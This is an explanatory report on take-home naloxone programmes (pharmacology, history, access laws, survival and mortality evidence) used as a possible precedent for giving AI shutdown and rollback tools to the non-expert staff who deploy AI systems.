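# Take-home naloxone as a precedent for giving AI shutdown and rollback tools to frontline deployers

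## Naloxone, the programmes that gave it to the public, and the question for AI

Naloxone is a medicine that reverses the effects of opioids, the family of drugs that includes heroin, morphine, methadone and fentanyl. For roughly its first two decades, only hospitals and ambulance crews used it. Since the 1990s, charities and health services have also given it, with brief training, to people outside health care to use on someone else who overdoses. This practice is called take-home naloxone. Recipients include drug users, their families and friends, and hostel staff. Police and fire crews now carry the drug too. Below, "layperson" means anyone who gives naloxone and is not a clinician.

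Take-home naloxone programmes moved an emergency tool from experts to the people nearest the emergency. They are a possible precedent for a proposal to give the organisations and non-expert staff who run artificial intelligence (AI) systems tools to shut those systems down or undo their actions.

### How an opioid overdose kills, and what naloxone does about it

Opioids kill mainly by stopping breathing, which becomes slow, irregular and shallow, and can then cease (Zoccal, 2026, *Pain relief but respiratory depression*). A small cluster of cells in the brainstem, the pre-Bötzinger complex, sets the rhythm of breathing. These cells carry mu-opioid receptors, the same proteins through which opioids relieve pain. When an opioid binds to these receptors, the cells become less active, according to the review *Opioid Analgesia and Opioid-Induced Adverse Effects*. Rising carbon dioxide or falling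 oxygen would normally make a person breathe harder, but opioids also weaken that response, so the body does less to correct the slowed breathing (*Effects of concurrent intravenous morphine sulfate and naltrexone hydrochloride*).

A few patients in Britain still receive heroin on prescription, and John Strang, a London addiction researcher, and his team measured their breathing while they injected it. *Take-Home Naloxone and the Prevention of Deaths from Heroin Overdose* (Strang, 2021) reports that one patient took about eight breaths a minute beforehand, with no pauses. Five minutes after the patient's regular 100 mg dose, there were pauses of thirty seconds or more. An hour later the breathing was still abnormal. This patient was used to the drug, and the danger is greater for someone who has lost tolerance, for example in prison, or who has also taken alcohol or sedatives.

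Naloxone binds to the same receptors as opioids without activating them. It competes with the opioid for these receptors, and the opioid's effect stops where naloxone displaces it. Naloxone dissolves easily in fat, so it enters the brain quickly. It takes about two minutes to work when injected into a vein, about five when injected into muscle, and between three and seven when given as a nasal spray.

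Naloxone also wears off quickly. The body clears half of a dose in about 65 minutes on average, according to *Higher doses of naloxone are needed in the synthetic opiod era*, and the useful effect can fade in as little as half an hour. Naloxone does not remove the opioid from the body, so if enough opioid remains when the naloxone has gone, it binds to the receptors again and breathing can fail a second time. In an experiment described in the same paper, sixteen healthy volunteers received morphine and then a low dose (0.4 mg) of naloxone, and severe depression of breathing returned within thirty minutes. This relapse may matter less with fentanyl, which is shorter-acting. It matters a great deal with long-acting opioids such as methadone, and patients may need repeated doses or a drip, potentially for days, according to *Buprenorphine to reverse respiratory depression from methadone overdose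 in opioid-dependent patients*.

The drug has two other limits. It works only against opioids, not against alcohol, cocaine or sedatives such as diazepam, so someone who has mixed heroin with diazepam may breathe again but stay heavily sedated. It can also bring on withdrawal within minutes in people dependent on opioids. Consultant360, a medical news site, lists symptoms including vomiting, diarrhoea, fever, shivering, a racing heart and raised blood pressure. Withdrawal is usually miserable rather than dangerous, but severe cases can involve disturbed heart rhythm and lung failure. Some people wake up angry, and some look for more opioids to cancel the naloxone.

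In a person with no opioids in the body, by contrast, naloxone is safe and does very little. A bystander who wrongly assumes that an unconscious stranger has overdosed on opioids therefore does almost no harm with the drug itself, though a delay in the right treatment could still do harm. Much of the case for giving naloxone to non-experts depends on this safety.

### What a programme hands out and teaches

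A take-home naloxone kit in Canada generally includes a carrying case, gloves, alcohol swabs, a face shield for rescue breathing, written instructions, and naloxone as an injection or a nasal spray (Moustaqim-Barrette, Dhillon and colleagues, 2021, *Take-home naloxone programs for suspected opioid overdose in community settings*). An early New York programme gave each participant a prescription for two doses, with refills as needed. Its training covered how to lower the risk of an overdose as well as how to respond to one (Worthington, Piper and colleagues, 2006, *Opiate users' knowledge about overdose prevention and naloxone in New York City*).

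Training begins with how to recognise an opioid overdose. The classic signs are little or no breathing, unresponsiveness and pinpoint pupils, though the *Brazilian Psychiatric Association Consensus for the Management of Acute Intoxication* warns that not every case shows all three. The helper calls an ambulance and gives rescue breaths, which supply oxygen until naloxone can act and can save a life even when no naloxone is available. The helper then gives a first dose of naloxone, watches for a few minutes, and gives a second dose if breathing has not recovered. After that the helper should stay, because the naloxone may wear off before the opioid does and a person who wakes in withdrawal may want to use again.

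Fischer, Asher and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, reviewed 41 studies of individual outcomes and found that naloxone training took a median of thirty minutes, ranging from two minutes to eight hours. Sessions became shorter as programmes moved from needles to sprays.

The product had to change before it suited untrained users. The first syringe British programmes used held five doses of 0.4 mg, which made it easy to give too much, and it came without a needle. Around 2010, staff in Glasgow began opening the boxes, adding needles and basic instructions, and resealing them. In 2013 the manufacturer brought out a version with needles included and the five doses marked on the barrel. Nasal sprays followed, in strengths from 1 mg to 4 mg (the nose absorbs only about half as much as muscle does). In Strang's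 comparison, the 1 mg spray delivers too little in the first five to ten minutes, when it matters most, and the 4 mg spray delivers too much. Most products now come in packs of two, so that a helper can start with one dose and add another.

A kit also has to be at hand when someone collapses, and often it is not. Strang cites surveys in which fewer than 10% of people who had received naloxone in Scotland were carrying it, compared with more than 40% in Norway. He would like a product that passes the "Levis Jeans test", meaning it fits comfortably in a pocket.

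### From a syringe exchange in Chicago to national programmes

Chemists in New York first made naloxone in the 1960s, and it entered clinical practice in the 1970s. The idea of sending it home with people came from interviews with drug users. At least half of those whom researchers asked had survived a serious overdose themselves, more had seen someone else have one, and other people were usually in the room. Strang and his co-authors drew the conclusion in the *British Medical Journal* in 1996: the witnesses were an emergency workforce that nobody had trained or equipped. (Strang has remained an advocate ever since, and he declares ties to companies that make naloxone products.)

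In the same year the Chicago Recovery Alliance, which ran a syringe exchange, began giving naloxone to drug users and the people close to them, after heroin had killed a growing number of its participants and staff. *Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration*, a history of a later scheme in Pittsburgh, describes this as the first known formal programme in the world. Jersey, in the Channel Islands, and Berlin followed in 1998. The Berlin pilot trained and equipped 124 people in sixteen months, according to the German review *Take-home naloxone*. *Overdose prevention for injection drug users* records that the Chicago programme equipped about 3,500 people between January 2001 and the middle of that decade, by which time programmes were also running in Baltimore, San Francisco, New Mexico and New York.

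American programmes spread with little official help. They learned from one another, and the Pittsburgh programme, which began in 2005, bought naloxone with money from T-shirt sales and donations from families who had lost someone to an overdose. Drug users received kits first, then families and other community members, and finally police. The earliest police schemes in the review by Fischer and colleagues date from 2013. By June 2014, 136 US programmes had given kits to 152,283 people, according to *Fatal overdose prevention and experience with naloxone*. But programmes existed in only 8% of US counties, and in only 12% of those with the highest opioid death rates, according to *The Emergency Department as an Opportunity for Naloxone Distribution*.

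Governments became involved later. Scotland announced the first national programme in 2010 and included prisoners on release, who are at especially high risk. Wales did something similar at about the same time. England left the decision to local services, which Strang considers a disadvantage for a contentious innovation. In November 2014 the World Health Organization issued guidelines on emergency naloxone for people without medical training. *Take-home emergency naloxone to prevent deaths from heroin overdose* (Strang, Bird and colleagues, 2014) called this a paradigm shift. Canada had programmes in two provinces before 2015 and in every province and territory by 2018. By the end of that year it had distributed more than 590,000 kits. In April 2018 the US Surgeon General urged communities to widen access.

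Opioid deaths in the United States rose from 33,091 in 2015 to 80,411 in 2021, largely because of illicit fentanyl. Naloxone distribution and deaths rose together for years, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show whether naloxone reduced deaths.

### The legal steps

Ordinary medicines law limited who could be given naloxone. A doctor normally prescribes a medicine to the patient who will take it, but a person in an overdose is unconscious and depends on someone else to have the naloxone. An English general practitioner, writing for IDHDP, a network of doctors concerned with drug policy, called the restriction "a crazy rule for naloxone". The doctor's city had handed out more than 1,000 kits to people who used drugs, but could not legally give one to the staff of a homeless hostel for their first-aid box, because the staff were not themselves at risk.

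Legislators and regulators removed the obstacle in several ways. Third-party prescribing lets a doctor prescribe naloxone to a parent, friend or hostel worker for use on somebody else. Under a standing order, a physician or health official authorises pharmacies or other organisations to supply anyone who meets its terms, without an individual prescription. Immunity laws protect people who give naloxone in an emergency from lawsuits and prosecution. Every US state had passed some version of these measures, known as naloxone access laws, by July 2017, according to *“Chill packs” self-administered olanzapine as psychiatric harm reduction for methamphetamine-induced psychosis*, a review that uses naloxone as a model for distributing a different drug. *The Prescribing and Education of Naloxone in a Large Academic Medical Center* counted standing orders in 42 states and the District of Columbia.

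The last step was sale without a prescription, which Australia, Canada, Italy and Ukraine, among other countries, already allowed by February 2023. That month, a panel of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously for it, as reported in HCPLive's *FDA approves Narcan nasal spray for over the counter use*. The FDA approved Narcan, a 4 mg nasal spray, for over-the-counter sale on 29 March 2023. Other strengths and forms still required a prescription at that point, according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Approves First OTC Naloxone Nasal Spray for Treatment of Opioid Overdoses*.

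Emergency doctors at a West Virginia hospital group had been able to order take-home naloxone for patients since 2022, and staff had promoted the option with talks and printed mousepads. In late 2023, the group used the state's standing order to put free kits in open boxes at its entrances. *Dispensing hope* (Kothe, Gray and colleagues, 2025) reports that people took 2,383 kits from four boxes in six months, compared with 17 ordered by doctors. The boxes were anonymous, so nobody knows who took the kits or how many they used, but the count shows that requiring a doctor's order had limited supply. Price can also limit it, as the over-the-counter spray costs about $45.

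### What the opponents said

The objections to giving naloxone to the public were reasonable. *An Evaluation of Naloxone Use for Opioid Overdoses in West Virginia* lists the main ones. Drug users might take larger or more frequent doses if they knew an antidote was at hand. Untrained people might fail to recognise an overdose. The naloxone might wear off, and the person might stop breathing again with nobody watching. Bystanders who thought they had the cure might not call an ambulance. Worthington and colleagues also recorded the worry that naloxone would replace an emergency call, along with fears of withdrawal and of the police.

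Some people feared deliberate abuse, since anyone who holds naloxone can throw a dependent person into withdrawal. Strang recalls that many drug users once resented naloxone as something staff gave to punish them or to expose a hidden dependence. But Wright, Oldham and colleagues (2006) were less worried about abuse after interviewing homeless drug users in a large British city for *Homeless drug users' awareness and risk perception of peer "Take Home Naloxone"*. They found people who could recognise an overdose and were willing to help if they had training and support, and concluded that earlier reports may have overplayed the potential for malicious use. This is only mildly reassuring, because it rests on a small number of interviews about what people would do.

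Disapproval also contributed to the resistance. NIDA (2016), the US government's drug research institute, listed stigma, ignorance of the drug and the fear of encouraging drug use among the reasons why public opinion was slow to approve. By 2010 supporters were losing patience, and *Preventing opiate overdose deaths* (2010) answered objections that it described as persisting without scientific evidence. That criticism was fair for some objections, but the one about naloxone wearing off was correct pharmacology, and programmes dealt with it by teaching people to call for help and stay with the person. The claim that naloxone would lead to riskier drug use was a prediction about behaviour, and only data could settle it.

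### The question for AI

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as sending payments or changing files. If a bank uses one to process refunds and it starts paying the wrong people, who should be able to stop it?

Three parties could hold the shutdown and rollback tools. The developer is the company that built the AI model and usually runs its servers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, in this case the bank. The frontline operator is the member of the bank's staff who works beside the system, sees the odd refunds go out, and may know nothing about how the model works. Developers are roughly in the position of hospitals before 1996, with the expertise and the most powerful tools, while frontline operators are in the position of the friend who was in the room during an overdose.

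The tool could shut the system down so that it takes no further actions. A milder option is suspension, which stops the system temporarily or removes the access of one user, agent or function. Rollback returns the model to an earlier version, or restores data and settings to their state before the system changed them. None of these closely matches a dose of naloxone, because naloxone gets a failing body working again and shutdown takes away a working system. The patient in the comparison is therefore the bank and its customers, and the agent is the opioid. Stopping the agent helps them only if the bank can carry on without it.

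The main worries about handing out such tools are misuse and complacency, and both have a counterpart in the naloxone debate. An operator might stop a system that was working properly because they panicked, misread the situation, acted out of spite or were tricked by an outsider. This is called wrongful activation, and it is similar to the malicious use that people feared with naloxone. People may also watch a system less closely, or prepare less for its failure, because they trust the stop button. The similar idea in the naloxone debate was risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure makes the risk seem smaller. One difference is that a drug user who takes a bigger dose risks their own life, whereas a bank that relaxes its checks mostly risks other people's money.

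Using naloxone to support giving out AI stop tools is an argument by analogy. It infers that because one case turned out well, a similar case probably will too. Supporters of take-home naloxone have argued the same way. Strang compares it to adrenaline pens for severe allergies and to public defibrillators, and describes each as a technique moved from specialists to the place where the crisis happens. He adds that moving the technique is only half the task, since people must also accept that non-specialists may properly use it. His comparison also contains a warning, since public defibrillators spread slowly, perhaps because both professionals and the public were unsure about them.

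Naloxone is a useful precedent for AI only if the programmes worked, judged by survival, death rates and behaviour, and if frontline AI deployment shares the features that made them work. Those features are fairly clear. Someone is usually present who can recognise an overdose after half an hour of training. The person needs help within minutes, before an expert can arrive. Naloxone works on the spot without the expert's cooperation, and an ambulance can follow. Each feature raises a factual question about AI, such as whether a bank clerk could tell an agent's wrong refunds from ordinary ones, or whether a button on the clerk's screen would reach an agent running on the developer's servers. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests the comparison directly, so the answers have to come from research on AI systems and the people who work with them, and each step from naloxone to AI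 is an inference.

A single difference could make even a close analogy fail, and the most likely one is how much harm a mistake can do. Naloxone has almost no effect on someone who has taken no opioids. Stopping the bank's agent by mistake might delay some refunds for an hour, but stopping a system that a hospital ward relies on, in the middle of a night shift, could hurt people.

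## Reports from laypeople who used naloxone

Much of the evidence on take-home naloxone comes from people who return to a syringe exchange or clinic for a new kit. Staff ask what happened to the old one and record the answer. If the person gave the naloxone to someone who had overdosed, and that person recovered, the programme counts a reversal. Thousands of these reports show that people with no medical training can recognise an overdose and give the drug. They are much weaker evidence of deaths prevented, because someone who recovered might have survived without naloxone.

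### Survival, and who gave the drug

Fischer and colleagues pooled laypeople's reports of using naloxone from 41 studies, most of them American. The studies covered 74,114 people and gave the outcome of 10,328 uses of naloxone. The person survived in 10,125 cases and died in 203. Anyone alive immediately after the naloxone counted as having survived, even if they died later.

| Who received the training and naloxone | Studies | Survived | Died | Pooled survival |
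|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use drugs | 30 | 8,686 | 100 | 98.3% |
| Family, friends and other community members | 6 | 239 | 10 | 95.0% |
| Police | 7 | 1,200 | 93 | 92.4% |

Two studies covered both of the first two groups. The pooled figures give more weight to the more precise studies, so they differ slightly from simple division. Survival was similar across doses, countries, years and lengths of training. In five later studies, published between 2018 and 2022, it was 96%.

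The groups in the table face different overdoses, so the table alone doesn't show that drug users are the best at using naloxone and police the worst. A friend is often in the room when breathing starts to fail, whereas police usually arrive only after somebody has noticed and phoned. Fischer and colleagues think this delay is a likely reason for the lower police figure.

Police records from New York State support these reports. *Naloxone administration by law enforcement officers in New York State (2015–2020)* (Pourtaher, Payne and colleagues, 2022) analysed 9,133 forms that officers filled in after giving naloxone. About 87% of the recipients survived, 7% died, and the officers did not know what happened to the rest. Police arrived before the ambulance in 86% of cases, typically by five minutes. Of the 520 people who died in those cases, only 27 were still breathing or at all responsive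 when the officer arrived.

The paper treats these 27 as the only ones who seemed to be alive, which is too strong a claim. Officers who arrived first found about 2,400 people who did not appear to be breathing, and at least 1,400 of them survived. Still, most of the deaths were among people who were in the worst condition when officers arrived, and a few had nothing to do with how well the officer used the spray. One recipient had already been dead for hours, and another died of stab wounds.

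Survival rates for people given naloxone by police look much better when researchers exclude those who had probably died before receiving it. *Comparison of Administration of 8-Milligram and 4-Milligram Intranasal Naloxone by Law Enforcement* (Payne, Stancliff and colleagues, 2024) excluded them, and about 99% of the remaining recipients survived. In a Scottish pilot in 2021, 656 of the 808 police officers who took compulsory training chose to carry naloxone. They used it 51 times and, according to police records reported in *‘I’m not going to leave someone to die’*, every recipient survived.

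There is less evidence on fire crews. By July 2022, New York's health department held 1,385 records of naloxone use by fire departments, compared with 11,683 by police and 16,567 by laypeople, who have no duty to report. *Naloxone Use and Outcomes in Prehospital and Emergency Department Care*, a small review of American medical records, covers 20 patients who received naloxone before the ambulance came, 11 of them from fire or police crews. Thirteen of the 20 recovered without needing more naloxone from the ambulance crew or the hospital. These records are a useful check on helpers' own reports, but the sample is tiny and the review does not separate fire crews from police.

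### What people do at an overdose

Reports collected at refill leave out everyone who never comes back. Metrebian, Dascal, Strang and colleagues (2026), in *Overdose reversal through peer intervention*, tried to reduce this problem in NalPORS, a study that followed people from the day they enrolled with a kit. Strang is a long-standing advocate of take-home naloxone. The study enrolled 1,025 people who used opioids, at 22 services in England, Scotland, Wales and Sweden. Participants got a monthly text message asking them to make contact if they had seen an overdose, a call at six months, and shop vouchers for taking part. Even so, the researchers followed only 594 people, or 58%.

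Of those, 160 (27%) saw at least one overdose within six months, and together they saw 278 overdoses. Participants who were not in drug treatment were more likely to see one (56%) than those who were (23%), but nearly nine in ten of the people enrolled were in treatment.

The researchers asked each of the 160 participants about one overdose. Naloxone was present in 90% of cases, and someone, usually the participant, gave it in 83%. In most cases the participant's kit was the only one present. Five people who were given naloxone died, though in each case the participant or the emergency services believed the person was already dead when they received it. Two more died without receiving any. When a kit was available but nobody used it, this was most often because the participant thought the person did not need it or because the person recovered, though in one case the participant panicked.

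The rest of the response was less consistent. Nearly all participants (95%) named at least one critical sign of an overdose, such as blue lips or a failure to respond, but only about half mentioned slow, shallow or absent breathing. Almost all reported an "appropriate" action besides giving naloxone, but trying to wake the person counted as one. Someone checked the person's breathing in 48% of cases and gave rescue breaths in 18%.

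Someone called an ambulance in only 43% of cases, which is worrying because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does. An older paper, *Overdose rescues by trained and untrained participants and change in opioid use* (Doe-Simkins, Quinn and colleagues, 2014), found that helpers called an ambulance, or had emergency staff on the scene, in about a quarter of 599 rescues in Massachusetts.

In linked interviews, participants told the NalPORS team that people who did not call for help often feared the police would come too. Researchers have heard this fear for two decades. Since 2011, New York has protected callers and the person who overdosed from most charges for possessing drugs. Pourtaher and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of calling were three times as high among people who understood that law. They also cite research from Baltimore in which people knew of a similar law but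 still feared the police.

### Who carries a kit, and who uses one

Carrying naloxone matters most away from home, and 38% of the overdoses in NalPORS happened in public places. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the prevalence of take-home naloxone* (Burton, McAuley and colleagues, 2021) pooled surveys of people who use drugs and found that 57% owned naloxone but only 20% carried it. Reported carriage depends heavily on how the question is worded. When interviewers asked kit owners whether they had naloxone on them that day, 13% said yes in Scotland and 8% in a study in London and Birmingham. When interviewers in North Carolina asked how often people carried it, half said always or mostly.

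More recent American surveys tend to find higher figures. Jacobson and Powell (2025) report in *Naloxone Knowledge, Carrying, Purchase, and Use* that 60.5% of respondents with self-reported opioid dependence and 10.6% of adults in general currently carry naloxone. *Exploration of weekly variation in naloxone possession and carriage* surveyed 40 New Yorkers weekly, all of whom used opioids. In 68% of their answers they had carried naloxone all the time, but some of them never reported a week of doing so. Many drug users in rural areas have no naloxone to carry. Only 36% of the 3,008 in *Correlates of Rural Naloxone Possession Among People Who Use Drugs* had any at the time. Those who do carry it tend to have other people in mind. "You can't Narcan yourself", one person in Seattle said in an interview for *I don’t let anybody die on my watch*.

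Naloxone was present at 90% of the overdoses in NalPORS, even though few people carry it. This is partly because nearly half of those overdoses happened in somebody's home, where a kit can be stored rather than carried. A second person may also have had one. In the Baltimore survey reported in *Fatal overdose prevention and experience with naloxone*, only 19% of people who had recently given naloxone said they regularly carried it. The 90% figure may also be too high, because a participant who had no kit and watched a friend die had good reason not to answer the researchers' texts.

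Naloxone use is concentrated among far fewer people than its distribution. *Broad-scale overdose education and naloxone distribution* (Troberg, Isendahl and colleagues, 2025) covers the first five years of a programme in Skåne, a county of 1.4 million people in southern Sweden. The programme's 52 clinics, syringe exchanges and other services trained 2,685 people at risk of overdose and recorded 2,364 refills, not counting replacements for expired kits. For 926 of those refills (39%), the old kit had been used to reverse an overdose. People had lost 741 kits and given away 328.

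Most participants trained at clinics that prescribe opioids such as methadone as treatment. They reported an average of 0.2 reversals each, compared with 1.4 for those who trained at syringe exchanges. Some of this gap may come from underreporting, since clinic patients might fear losing take-home medication if they admitted to being around drug use. But the gap also fits the NalPORS finding that people outside treatment see far more overdoses.

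Fifty people, whom the researchers call "Supersavers", had each used naloxone at least three times. They were under 2% of everyone trained, yet they performed 292 of the 536 reversals that the researchers could trace to individuals. The number of kits or trained people is therefore a poor measure of how ready a community is. If AI stop tools followed the same pattern, which is only a guess, most of the useful shutdowns would come from a few operators who happen to work where things go wrong.

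### Errors, extra doses and withdrawal

Helpers can fail to recognise an overdose, or give naloxone to someone who is not having one. The first error almost never appears in these reports, because nobody fills in a form about an overdose they missed. Pourtaher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many officers saw the signs and hesitated.

The second error seems to be uncommon among New York police. About 95% of the people they treated were breathing slowly or not at all. When police arrived first, only 10 of 7,845 people had neither slowed breathing nor a loss of responsiveness. However, the officers wrote these descriptions themselves, after they had decided to give the drug.

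Outside reviewers judged first responders in Michigan less favorably, though their basic medical training should, if anything, make them better at using naloxone than laypeople. Mastenbrook, Emrick and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Basic Life Support First Responder Naloxone Administration Protocol Adherence*, checked the records of 100 patients and classed 23 uses as inappropriate. Eleven of those patients were breathing adequately, eight were in cardiac arrest with no reason to suspect opioids, and the records of the other four lacked enough detail to tell.

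The order of treatment was a bigger problem. Michigan's protocol told crews to help the patient breathe with a mask and bag before giving naloxone, but in 56 cases they did not, although 42 of those patients clearly needed it. Crews were also more likely to skip this step when they knew that the patient used drugs. Giving naloxone to someone who is breathing well does little harm, but leaving someone without oxygen while preparing the spray can do real damage. The new tool seems to have distracted some crews from the mask and bag, an older tool that works whatever is impairing the patient's breathing.

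Some laypeople also use folk remedies. In NalPORS, nine participants reported that someone had walked the person who had overdosed around, and four reported that someone had injected the person with a stimulant, which the researchers class as harmful. In Massachusetts, helpers slapped the person in more than a third of the rescues for which staff recorded whether this happened.

NalPORS participants reported that 38% of the people who overdosed had also taken street benzodiazepines (sedatives like diazepam) and 23% had been drinking alcohol. Naloxone doesn't reverse the effects of either, so a helper who keeps giving doses until the person wakes may give more than is needed to restore breathing.

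Police in New York gave two doses on average, and many reportedly gave the second immediately, before the first could have worked. In 2016 and 2017 the state replaced their 2 mg device, which needed assembly, with a ready-to-use 4 mg spray. The average number of doses did not fall, although each now held twice as much. Pourtaher and colleagues suspect this was because officers could give the second dose sooner. In Massachusetts, a single 2 mg dose was enough in about half of the rescues, though these rescues mostly took place before fentanyl spread.

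Manufacturers responded to fentanyl with stronger products, including an 8 mg spray that US regulators approved in 2021. Payne and colleagues tested it with the New York State Police. From March 2022 to August 2023, three of the force's eleven troops carried the 8 mg spray and the other eight kept the 4 mg one. They compared 101 people who received the 8 mg spray with 253 who received the 4 mg spray.

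Survival was 99.0% with the 8 mg spray and 99.2% with the 4 mg spray. Officers gave about as many doses of each, averaging 1.58 with 8 mg and 1.67 with 4 mg. But signs of opioid withdrawal, including vomiting, appeared in 37.6% of the 8 mg group and 19.4% of the 4 mg group. (The published report puts the risk at 2.51 times as high, but that is the odds ratio. The ratio of the percentages is about 1.9.) Anger or combativeness was slightly more common with 8 mg, at 10.9% against 7.9%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

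The three troops with the 8 mg spray all worked in eastern New York, so the local drug supply may have differed, and there were too few deaths to detect a small difference in survival. But the test gives no reason to prefer the 8 mg spray, and the extra withdrawal is a good reason to avoid it. Vomiting is especially dangerous because someone who is still sedated may inhale the vomit.

### How much training people need

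In the studies that Fischer and colleagues reviewed, longer training was not associated with better survival. This is weak evidence that training length does not matter, because the programmes differed in many other ways and nearly everyone survived in every programme.

Doe-Simkins and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between 91 rescues by untrained helpers and 508 by people who had taken the Massachusetts programme's course, which lasted between 5 and 60 minutes. The untrained helpers had used one of the programme's kits before their first visit, having got it from a friend or found it on the person who had collapsed. Among rescues with a recorded result, naloxone worked in 96% of the untrained ones and 97% of the trained ones. Untrained helpers were about as likely to give rescue breaths (52%, against 47% of trained helpers) and equally likely to stay with the person (89% in both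 groups).

Many of the "untrained" helpers had probably learned what to do from friends who had taken the course, so the label overstates the contrast. An untrained person whose attempt failed also had less reason to visit the programme and report it. But *First Aid Education for Opioid Overdose Poisoning*, a review of 59 studies, describes two other comparisons, with 173 people in total, that also found no clear difference in how trained and untrained people helped.

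Better teaching can still improve technique. In a simulation described in the same review, people who took a short, enhanced web lesson were more likely to check breathing and to give naloxone correctly than people who saw a standard presentation of under three minutes. It is uncertain whether this carries over to a real emergency. Researchers largely do not know how well knowledge test scores predict what people do at an overdose, according to *Multi-informant Implementation and Intervention Outcomes of Opioid Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution*, a study of training in New York City.

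Some of what people learn in naloxone training fades. Nath, Scharf and colleagues (2020), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of a Law Enforcement Intranasal Naloxone Training Program*, surveyed police in Maryland after a 75-minute course. Most answers held up or improved over six months, but the share of officers who knew the correct dose fell from 62% to 53%. Forgetting the dose matters less with a spray that holds a fixed amount. The share who felt confident about using naloxone also fell, from 81% at one month to 68% at six. Fewer officers answered the later survey, so part of the change may reflect who replied.

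A few minutes of instruction is probably enough for someone to use a naloxone spray. Supporting the overdose victim's breathing and calling for help need more work, as even trained people often neglect them.

### How many would have lived anyway

The survival figures are probably too high, partly because of who reports back. In 18 of the studies that Fischer and colleagues reviewed, researchers heard only from people who returned on their own, and the median study had follow-up data on 10.5% of participants. In the 12 studies that scheduled follow-up, the median was 74.5%. Both successes and failures go unreported, so the true number of reversals is certainly higher than the reported number. But if people whose friend died are less likely to return, the reported survival rate is too high.

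Fischer and colleagues tested for one form of bias by estimating how many studies with poor results might have gone unpublished. Adding six hypothetical studies to account for these lowered overall survival only from 97.3% to 96.5%. This adjustment cannot correct for people missing from the existing studies. In 17 of the 41 studies, the researchers also had little or no independence from the staff who ran the programme.

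A larger problem is that most people survive an overdose without naloxone. Metrebian and colleagues cite an older estimate that one in 20 to 30 overdoses is fatal. *Effectiveness of bystander naloxone administration and overdose education programs*, an earlier review, combined four studies with 66 witnessed overdoses. None of the 39 people who received naloxone from a layperson died. Of the 27 who did not receive it, 22 recovered, three died, and the outcome for two is unknown. The difference favours naloxone, but helpers did not choose at random whom to treat, and three deaths are very little evidence.

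The estimate of lives saved depends heavily on this background risk. If one in 25 of the 10,328 people in the main review would have died without naloxone, there would have been roughly 413 deaths. Since 203 people did die, naloxone would have saved about 210. If the risk was one in nine, as among the 27 people who went without naloxone, it would have saved about 940. The real number could lie outside this range, because helpers may have kept naloxone for the people who looked worst, and some of those people would have had an ambulance in time anyway. Under either assumption, naloxone would have saved a small fraction of the 10,125 people who survived.

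## Whether deaths fell: population studies, trials and models

If helpers save even one in twenty of the people they treat, a place with plenty of naloxone should have fewer overdose deaths than it would have without it. Researchers have looked for this difference in the death records of towns and countries, and in two randomised trials. Most of the evidence points to fewer deaths, but the effect is probably modest. The case for an effect also depends heavily on one Massachusetts study, whose headline figure is probably too high.

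### Massachusetts

Massachusetts began training bystanders in September 2006. Public health workers without medical qualifications taught drug users, relatives and social service staff in sessions of 10 to 60 minutes, and gave them kits with two doses of nasal naloxone. *Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution* (Walley, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) covers the 19 cities and towns with at least five opioid deaths in every year from 2004 to 2006. They had about 30% of the state's population and almost half of its fatal opioid overdoses. By the end of 2009 the programme had trained 2,912 people there, who reported 327 rescues.

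The researchers treated each town in each year from 2002 to 2009 as a separate case, giving 152 town-years. They grouped these by how many residents per 100,000 the programme had trained so far, and compared death rates with those in town-years when it had trained nobody. This method, called an interrupted time series, tests whether deaths depart from their earlier trend once a programme arrives.

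| People trained per 100,000 residents | Death rate compared with no training, unadjusted | Adjusted | 95% confidence interval (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.91 |
| More than 100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.76 |

A ratio of 0.73 means a 27% lower death rate, and the confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The adjusted figures account for age, sex, race, poverty, addiction treatment, a steady trend over time, and the share of opioid prescriptions going to people who got them from many doctors at once.

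Better health care in these towns should have reduced deaths from other causes too, so Walley and colleagues repeated the analysis using the ratio of overdose deaths to cancer deaths and found the same pattern. A single state office certifies all fatal poisonings, so differences in how towns recorded them are unlikely to explain the result. Hospital visits for overdoses did not change detectably, perhaps because the course taught people to call an ambulance and the extra visits offset any overdoses it prevented.

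A more serious problem is that from 2008 every town had some trained residents, which left no comparison group. Twelve of the 19 towns had none in 2006, and five had none in 2007. The town-years with the most training came largely from 2008 and 2009, so the model mostly compares them with earlier years and relies on a straight-line trend to estimate what would have happened without naloxone. If changes in the local drug supply after 2007 pushed deaths above or below that trend, the training would look less or more effective than it was.

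A second analysis partly avoids this problem by splitting the towns each year at the median for training. If more training saves more lives, the upper half should have had the lower death rate, but it did not. Compared with no training, the adjusted death rate was 29% lower in the lower half and 22% lower in the upper half, where the confidence interval (0.60 to 1.01) just includes no effect. Walley and colleagues report that, before adjustment, the upper half had the same death rate as town-years with no training. They suggest that the absolute number of trained people matters more than a town's rank. They may be right, but the evidence that more training saves more lives is weaker than it appears in the table.

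The effect also looks too large for the number of rescues. Together, these towns had at least 95 opioid deaths a year before the programme, so a 27% reduction would mean at least 51 fewer deaths over 2008 and 2009 alone. But participants reported 327 rescues over the whole period, and if one overdose in 20 is fatal, those rescues would have saved about 16 lives. Unreported rescues could explain some of the difference, and the training may have prevented some overdoses. A reduction of about 9%, the smallest within the confidence interval for low enrolment, would fit the reported rescues much better.

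*Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, a later study of all 351 of the state's municipalities, links lower opioid death rates to pharmacies that supplied naloxone without an individual prescription. The earlier result points in the same direction, but pharmacies may have joined such schemes first in places that were also taking other steps to reduce overdoses.

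### Scotland, where total deaths rose

Scotland's national programme began in January 2011. Its evaluators knew that total deaths would be a poor test, because opioid deaths had been rising for a decade as the country's drug users aged. They looked instead at people just out of prison, who have often lost their tolerance to opioids. At the end of the 1990s, about one in 200 men with a history of injecting died of an overdose within two weeks of leaving a Scottish prison, according to *Study‐design in pandemics*.

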